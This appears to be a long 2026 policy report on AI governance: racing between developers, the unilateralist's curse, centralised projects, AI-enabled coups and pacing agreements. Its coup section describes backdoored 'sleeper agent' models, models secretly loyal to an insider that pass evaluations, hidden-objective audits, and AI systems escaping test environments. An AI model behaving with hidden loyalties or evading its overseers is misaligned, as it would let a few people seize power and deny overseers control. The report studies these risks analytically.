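More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

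Knowledge also makes the race more dangerous in this model, which somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to redact details of its research pace. But the model doesn't include agreements, and companies that want to slow down together need to know what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) cites a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

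In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team would choose complete safety and face no risk. This result follows from assuming that enough care removes all danger and that a team hurries only because of its rivals. Both assumptions may fail in the test case, because the evaluators can't agree on what would make the run safe, and a government that owned the project might want the successor for its army or its economy.

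### Fewer developers or a common rule

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Consolidation improves welfare in only some of the cases modeled.

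In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them, and the lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab is willing to wait another month only if the wait lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains on the others by hurrying, and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

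| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 75% |
| Three labs, one of which slows down alone | 57% |
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed how fast the labs race. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it, to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller. The common rule also cuts research to 0.06% of compute, and no company has offered to cut it nearly that far.

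The comparison between arrangements is more useful than the percentages. With N = 1, the threshold is 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. A merger therefore slows the labs no more than a binding rule would, and going from three labs to two achieves far less than either. Supporters of one project need to show that governments could merge the developers more easily than they could enforce a rule on them.

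Experiments have not yet settled whether having a rival makes development less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, but the main findings came from exploratory analysis. Every version of the experiment included a rival, so it can't show what happens without one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can be more dangerous than one even if none of them is selfish or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can take a step that affects them all. Each member judges the step independently and sometimes gets it wrong. Because one member is enough to take the step, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Many people could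 have released wild rabbits in Australia, but in 1859 Thomas Austin did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

Suppose a training run would be harmful, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If N developers decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^N. That is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

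AI developers' mistakes are correlated, though. Suppose that with probability x a shared cause, such as a flawed test they all use, misleads every developer. Otherwise, each errs independently with probability q. The chance that at least one of the N developers goes ahead is then x + (1 − x)(1 − (1 − q)^N). The table holds each developer's total chance of error at 5% and varies how much of it comes from the shared cause.

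| Part of each developer's 5% that is shared | One project | Five projects | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Half | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| Four-fifths | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The more alike the developers are, the less a merger would reduce the unilateralist's curse. But similarity also weakens the argument that independent teams catch each other's errors, because no team will point out a flaw that misleads them all. Supporters of several projects can't assume that the teams are alike in one argument and different in the other.

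Developers could also correct this bias without merging. Bostrom and colleagues show that it disappears if everyone in the group defers to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest. A single project with one director has much the same effect, and leaves a 5% chance of error. If five developers accepted a binding majority vote, the harmful run would go ahead only if at least three of them voted for it by mistake. The chance of that is about 0.1% if their errors are independent, and about 2.5% if half of each developer's errors are shared. A single project could hold such a vote among its own evaluators, provided its director had to obey the result.

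Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken objection could block a beneficial run. The same could happen when a model needs the approval of several governments.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse affects only people who fail to correct for it. A careful developer could ask why nobody else had gone ahead, and demand better evidence before going ahead itself. Bostrom and colleagues had worked out such a correction, but to use it, each developer must know roughly how many others face the same choice. A company that expects to profit from the run also has a reason not to check whether it is being too optimistic.

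Another objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that society often makes good use of overconfident people. For instance, a researcher can safely be too hopeful about a new drug because later trials will reveal the side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI is all three. An unreleased successor fits this description well, since there is no later trial between its training and its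 first use inside the company.

### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several on racing, security and power. They expect one project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could reduce some of it anyway. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A larger American lead would leave more time to slow down, but China might centralise too, and do so faster. They also can't tell whether theft would become less likely, because a single project would be better defended but also a more tempting target.

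They are more confident that one project would concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor, leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI, and work more closely with the US government. A small group could also more easily use it against everyone else. They have seen no set of checks strong enough to bind a project that powerful.

Their best guess is therefore that centralising would do more harm than good, but they hold it loosely and published the analysis as a rough research note. They are surer that nobody should be very confident that centralising is good. They name several ways they could be wrong:

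- only a single project may be able to protect its weights well enough;
- governments may fail to regulate racing between companies;
- China may be unable to speed up as much as the United States;
- someone may design checks that do hold a single project back.

Their conclusion also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Gan's main scenario uses a figure of 75% for development at full speed, though the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Anyone who accepts a figure close to Gan's will worry less about who controls the project and more about how to slow it down.

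Critics have made two main replies. The first is that a single project would be slow, and that slowness is a benefit. Hadshar and Davidson treat bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it might let China catch up, but it would also give safety researchers more time. The historical evidence on whether centralising slows work is disputed. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the bomb, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on one before. Some people blame slow progress in nuclear fusion on public money being concentrated on one type of reactor, while others think the necessary materials did not exist yet. Bureaucracy would also slow safety work, so a deliberate limit on training runs would be a better way to give researchers that time. A centralised project can also be fast, as Forethought's Intelsat design would be.

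The other reply is that each extra project is another chance of building a misaligned system. If five projects each carry an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one builds a misaligned system is about 23%. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, which depends on differences of opinion, but this risk exists even if all five projects agree on every judgment.

Extra projects are also extra attempts to solve the problem. If each had an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align its system, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five succeeded. That developer could share the method, or use its own system to examine the others. Which effect is larger depends on whether one safe system can protect people from an unsafe one. It probably can while AI systems are no better than people at causing harm, because people can still contain the unsafe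 one. If a misaligned system could design a weapon that nobody can defend against, four aligned systems would do little to protect people. The case for fewer projects therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

### One body for pre-training

An intermediate proposal would give one body a monopoly on pre-training, together with safety testing. The body would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them, build products and compete for customers. In a fuller version, at least five or six companies would do this, and the law would ban the body from any other activity, including selling services and lobbying.

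Such a body would have no domestic rival in pre-training, so it could delay a run without losing customers to another developer. It also could not charge monopoly prices to the public or decide how people use AI. These are advantages over a project that builds and sells its models.

For self-improving AI, however, the most important power stays with the body. It would need AI research agents for its work, and the proposal lets it train them. It would decide how to divide its compute, what goals the successor should have, when to start a run and how to use the model internally. In the test case, the body's own system would make the request and the body would rule on it. Private companies would probably learn about the successor only once it existed. The proposal limits the body's power over the market much better than it limits the body's use of a model it has not shared.

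The boundary between the two stages is also weak. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and can itself be a large undertaking, as OpenAI's delayed run in August 2026 showed. If private companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they would race at that stage instead. A regulator would have to cap that stage too, which would come close to regulating every developer. The companies would also need either copies of the weights, which could then be stolen from more places, or access through the body's computers, which the body could cut off.

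Hadshar and Davidson mention an alternative that keeps several projects but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This separates the people who want a training run from those who judge it. It also addresses the unilateralist's curse, since one optimistic company could no longer go ahead alone. But it works only if the central body can detect undeclared training runs.

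### What 2026 has tested

The events of 2026 bear on only some of these premises. The clearest support for the claim that competing developers cut back on safety is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, which it justified by pointing to competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in the year while others carried on. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made a narrower version of the same promise. Competition seems to have discouraged promises to pause but helped spread outside evaluation, which is less of a burden on developers.

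The White House Accord may not change that. Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. In his model, if all three labs raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their compute, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because they respond by racing harder. This supports limiting speed, which a government could do with or without a merger.

Nobody has tested whether fewer projects would mean less rivalry, because no two leading developers have merged. The year's events also did not show whether a single project would be better protected from theft. The most serious known security failures involved AI systems escaping their test environments, and a single project would run such tests too.

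Those failures weaken any argument that relies on developers making independent errors, because OpenAI and Anthropic have separate staff and still made much the same kind of mistake. But researchers at Amazon found the flaw in Fable's safeguards that Anthropic had missed, so outsiders sometimes catch what a developer overlooks.

The Hugging Face attack also weakens the claim that one decision-maker can stop, because OpenAI alone had authority over the test and let it continue after several warnings. The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June shows that a central authority can act quickly, though the flaw that prompted it may have been minor.

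In June, having several AI companies protected customers from depending on one supplier, but it did much less to protect them from a government that could influence all the suppliers at once. Customers who lost Fable in the suspension could turn to other companies' models, which they could not have done if Anthropic had been the only developer. But OpenAI limited its own release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners the same month.

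## Concentration of control and the seizure of power

Critics of concentrated control worry that the people who run the most capable AI could use it to take over a country, and some of the people who run it share that worry. In September 2026 Sam Altman named people losing control to AI and "too much concentration of power" as two main dangers, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks avoiding the first could lead to the second. If companies learn to control superintelligent AI, it will obey "a tiny handful of people", he wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

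### Market, organisation and state

"Concentration" can mean that a few companies make most of the sales in a market, that a few people inside an organisation give orders nobody can overrule, or that a few people hold political power over a whole country. These often occur together but don't have to.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Counting only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the index for compute use in December 2025 was about 2,200, so none of the five dominates. But the index doesn't measure how control is divided within each company, so it would be the same if committees ran Meta and xAI instead of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

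ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, is the opposite case. No shareholder controls it, and a separate supervisory board appoints its executives and can dismiss them. It also has little political power, because the Dutch government decides which of those machines it may export. In China, many developers compete under a government that one party controls.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes corporate concentration, which comes from advantages in data and compute, from state concentration, which comes from surveillance and automated government. It predicts that both will leave individuals with less freedom. But the two need different remedies, because a stronger board can restrain a chief executive but not a president who gives the company orders.

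Political power can also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar describes a country where elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out policy, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They controlled the army and the KGB, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

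In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with coups that don't involve AI, which show why a few refusals can matter so much. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied military coups in Ghana, found that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince other units that the coup is bound to succeed, and visible refusals make that harder.

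Suppose a plot needs the help of 50 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, all 50 go along about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, all five go along about 59% of the time. Real plotters choose helpers they trust, which would improve their odds in both cases, but a plot that needs fewer people would still be less likely to be refused or exposed.

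Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could remove the need for cooperation.

**Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, whatever the law says. This could happen openly if buyers specify only that the systems follow the chain of command. A developer can also create a mild version of this personal loyalty by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. xAI said it hadn't intended this and changed the model's instructions.

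**Hidden loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving them. An army or ministry that adopted the model would then have installed someone else's agent. Experiments suggest that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

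Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. All four teams knew there was something to look for, which an ordinary evaluator would not.

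A few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design to gain power. Developers already have better models than the public does. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Companies can also run their models on far more compute than customers can afford. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, loosely guesses perhaps 10,000 times as much.

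### What self-improvement adds

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. To estimate the size of this effect with the growth model, suppose one developer is four months behind another on the same curve and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software would be.

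| Years since the leader started | Accelerating (λ = 1.2) | Steady (λ = 1) | Slowing (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The follower is four months behind throughout, but in the accelerating case that lag produces a much larger gap in capability in the third year than in the first. The calculation assumes that the follower copies nothing from the leader, which has rarely been true so far.

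A developer whose AI system improves itself also needs fewer employees. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave, but staff could also make that threat against a chief executive who was planning something illegal. The threat would be much less effective if AI did nearly all the research.

A model that does research could also pass a hidden loyalty on to its successor. In the test case, someone who had tampered with the existing system might not need to tamper with the new one. The evaluators might miss this because they would mostly be testing whether the successor escapes its developers' control. A model that faithfully served one executive might pass those tests.

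### How long a lead lasts

The best-measured lag is between closed models and open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI puts the same gap at 8 points on its capabilities index. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take more than six months, so the four-month figure is probably less precise than it looks.

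Other measurements give longer lags.

| Measurement | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, 2026 | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

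*How far behind are open models?* suggests the gap on real work is even larger, because developers of open models focus more on benchmark scores. Edwards and Emberson add that their figure probably understates the gap when closed developers have stronger models they haven't released.

One closed developer's lead over another is harder to estimate because each keeps its newest models private. METR's figures allow a rough calculation. If Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times the old pace and developers overall at 1.4 times, Anthropic's lead over the average developer grows each year by about six months of progress at the old pace. But the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's models, and rivals may also have faster unreleased models.

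So far, rivals have caught up with every leader. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and others work out the method and copy it. This counts against the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI's advantages systematically eliminate competition. But future leads may last longer if developers keep their best systems for internal research, because rivals learn a lot from products they can use.

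A lead of a few months is too short to build an army of robots, although it might be long enough for damaging cyberattacks. A lead matters only when someone seizes power through exclusive access to the most capable AI. A president with loyal automated troops can use them at home even if another country has better ones. A hidden loyalty in an AI model works until someone finds it, even if every rival has an equally capable model.

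### Courts, armies and rival companies

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain why the institutions that normally correct abuses would fail.

Those institutions worked in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and enough legislators got into the building to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon gave way within about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, after the danger had passed. If all the troops had obeyed him, they could have kept the legislators out.

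Hadshar doubts that such checks will keep working by themselves. In an interview with Qureshi, she says that they developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and that leaders with large AI workforces might go around them. Her doubt is plausible for a court that needs months to rule, but less so for a legislature that can refuse in advance to pay for automated troops.

Armies are still almost entirely human, so nobody could stage a fully automated coup today. Replacing soldiers would take years and large budgets, and outsiders would notice. Officials and analysts who work at computers would be easier to replace, and governments could do it gradually through ordinary software purchases.

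People plotting to seize power with an AI would also have to trust it, because a system capable of taking over a country for them might keep control for itself. This risk would worry a careful person, but overconfident people might dismiss it, and their attempt could make it easier for a misaligned system to take power.

Rival companies could help investigators examine a suspicious model, and could offer courts and legislatures systems of similar quality. But they could do this only if the government left them free to act, and OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that the government might not.

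### Companies and state projects

A chief executive who wanted political power would have no soldiers, so they would need to sell a compromised model to the armed forces or find an ally in government. But they might find it easier to tamper with a model unnoticed, because a company may have nobody independent watching its training runs.

A head of state already commands armed forces and can keep an AI project secret from most legislators. Leaders can also remove the watchdogs inside their own governments. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. In one night in January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies.

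Separating the organisation that builds the AI from the one that commands the army helps guard against a seizure of power. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and a month later a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's response. If the Pentagon had owned the model, no outside company could have refused. A state project is therefore probably more exposed to takeover by its own leader, and a private one to secret tampering. A project in which a company built models under military command could have both weaknesses.

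### When capability spreads

One response is to let many people have powerful AI, so that nobody has a decisive advantage. The economist Basu notes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. This is a reasonable argument for having more than one powerful state, but a weak one for giving the technology to everyone, since only a few governments could build a bomb and anyone can copy model weights.

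AI that anyone can download also helps attackers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model used the corrected code that Firefox's makers publish when they fix a security flaw, before every user has the update. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

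A developer can block a customer who misuses a closed model, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Giving access to several chosen institutions avoids much of this problem. Congress, the courts, allied governments and a few competing companies could all have models close to the best, and criminals would have to steal them. Someone would still have to choose those institutions, and if a president chose only friends, wider access to the technology would not spread power.

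### What each safeguard would block

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of access. Five proposed safeguards most directly address misuse by insiders.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who would enforce it | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on whose instructions an AI may follow | Orders to help someone seize power | The developer, through training | Published company rules |
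| Approval by several people for changes to a model's goals | Tampering by one insider | The developer, with outside auditors | Partial company controls |
| Logs open to outsiders | Secret tampering and misuse | Auditors, regulators and courts | Limited access by agreement |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Exclusive use by a company or president | The legislature | Commercial models and subpoenas |
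| Protection of whistleblowers | Plots that need employees' silence | Courts and government agencies | Laws in California and the EU |

Anthropic has gone furthest in setting rules for which instructions a model should follow. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. It says such plans have always needed many people's cooperation, and that Claude should refuse as a soldier or an official might. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from customers. These rules could stop a customer, and perhaps an executive who only asks the model for help, but not someone who can retrain it. Anthropic's constitution also does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models.

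Armed forces could require similar rules in the AI they buy. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes that military systems refuse to take part in coups and need several independent authorisations for extreme actions. American soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, but no general law requires the same of AI that replaces them.

Requiring several people to approve changes would make hidden tampering harder, if nobody can bypass the requirement. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without permission, and claims of "white genocide" in South Africa began appearing in its replies in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and then published the instructions. Anthropic announced the same month that two people must authorise access to its model weights. That protects against theft, but it doesn't mean that several people must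 agree on the goals a new model is trained to pursue.

The approvers also need to be independent of the person they are meant to restrain. US missile crews need at least two officers to launch, so one rogue officer can't launch alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. If a chief executive chooses all the approvers, the approval rule protects the company from junior staff but does little to restrain the chief executive.

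Logs would let outsiders check what a company had trained a model to do. The auditing experiment suggests that outsiders need the training data as well as the finished model. METR's staff at Anthropic have some of this access, but Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement that provides it. No American law gives outsiders a continuing view of a developer's internal logs. The EU's logging rules concern high-risk products and have been delayed. A regulator with its own copy of the records would be better placed than an auditor who must ask the company for them, because the company could not delete that copy. The regulator would need excellent security, since the records would also be useful to thieves.

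Legislatures can demand information that a company or a president would prefer to keep private. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Legislators and judges also need good AI of their own to check an executive branch that uses it heavily. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. The federal purchasing agency ended that arrangement during the dispute with the Pentagon, so Congress and the courts could no longer get Claude through it either. A separate budget and contract for each branch would prevent a repeat.

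Whistleblowers may be the most useful safeguard while companies still have large staffs, because one person can expose a plot without anyone's approval. But California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk by large numbers of casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be protected, unless the company had also broken another part of the law. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it.

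Legislators could fix this by explicitly protecting any employee or contractor who reports hidden loyalties or unauthorised changes to a model's goals, whether to a legislature or to the executive. They would have to act fairly soon, because the protection becomes less useful each time AI replaces someone who might have reported a problem.

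## Agreements between rivals on the pace of development

Safeguards inside one company or country do not restrain its rivals. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and influence without making anyone safer. Rivals can avoid this by agreeing on pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. But they may keep racing even if they would all rather slow down.

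### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace their development or race. If both pace, each gets a result worth 4. If both race, each gets 2, because both take more risks. A developer that paces while the other races gets 0. The outcome depends on what a developer gets by racing while the other paces.

| A developer's choice | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
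|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If mutual pacing is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and pacing alone 0, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is better when p is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side only needs enough assurance that the other will keep its word.

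If racing while the rival paces is worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, the expected value of racing is 3p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival paces. That is more than the 4p expected from pacing, whatever the value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 although they would each get 4 if both paced. Assurance doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will pace still gains by racing.

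Only punishment changes the result. When its rival keeps to the agreed pace, a side gains 1 by breaching the agreement, so the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least 1 to offset that gain. If inspectors would catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2. If they would catch a tenth, it must be at least 10, which is twice what the cheating side could win.

Suppose the penalty falls only on a party that races while the other keeps the agreement, and let k be its expected size. Pacing is the better choice for a developer when p, the probability that its rival keeps the agreement, is at least 2/(1 + k). The agreement is still fragile if k is exactly 1, because pacing is then worthwhile only for a developer that is certain its rival will keep the agreement.

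| Expected penalty | How likely the rival must be to pace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |

Punishment therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the two sides still need some trust.

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also punish a breach by going back to racing. Suppose they choose every month, and a cheat gets 5 a month until the other side notices and 2 a month after that. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone wins the race and ends the game, the threat deters cheating only if the other side would notice within ten months. If the chance is 30%, the other side must notice within three months, the length of the run in the test case. Retaliation therefore deters less as the end of the race gets closer. The calculation also leaves out the prize for winning, which would make cheating more attractive.

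### What the developers proposed

In July 2026 staff at frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted companies to be able to slow down later but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to do so yet.

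The signatories' personal comments show that they agreed on little else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and worries that they could become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like developers to design the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort works only if it is international.

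In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training halts. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order.

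1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. He would also keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States.

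The replies were less supportive than they sounded. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. For self-improving AI, this is almost no concession, because the research happens during internal use. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta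 had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

According to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin writes that the companies see this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but it is an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race even with the assurance. When Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the staff statement, he similarly wrote that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally and that everyone must coordinate.

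If the companies mean this, evaluators who can confirm that rivals are keeping their promises might be nearly enough to sustain an agreement. But their investors may see it differently. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the September calls for restraint, and a company that took the lead while its rivals held back would be worth much more. Chief executives may therefore sincerely say they prefer mutual restraint even though the stock market would reward them for breaking it.

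Amodei clearly thinks he faces a different strategic situation with China. Anthropic argues in a paper on US-Chinese competition that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Until he does, it is hard to know how much more he values everyone stopping than everyone racing.

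### What governments and campaigners asked for

In late September a group of heads of state and government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which calls for countries to manage AI risk together through a new international institution. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation, called this an excellent first step but wanted much more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) backed a demand by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also asked governments to invest in verification hardware that would make a deal between the US and China possible, and not to shield companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

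Türk and Brakel want limits now, while the staff statement calls only for the means to impose them. US Representative Yassamin Ansari went further in November, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström also thinks the industry should stop. He compares it to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei only wants it to drive a little slower.

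An earlier campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. With a few weeks left, governments have not come close to agreeing.

### What has happened since

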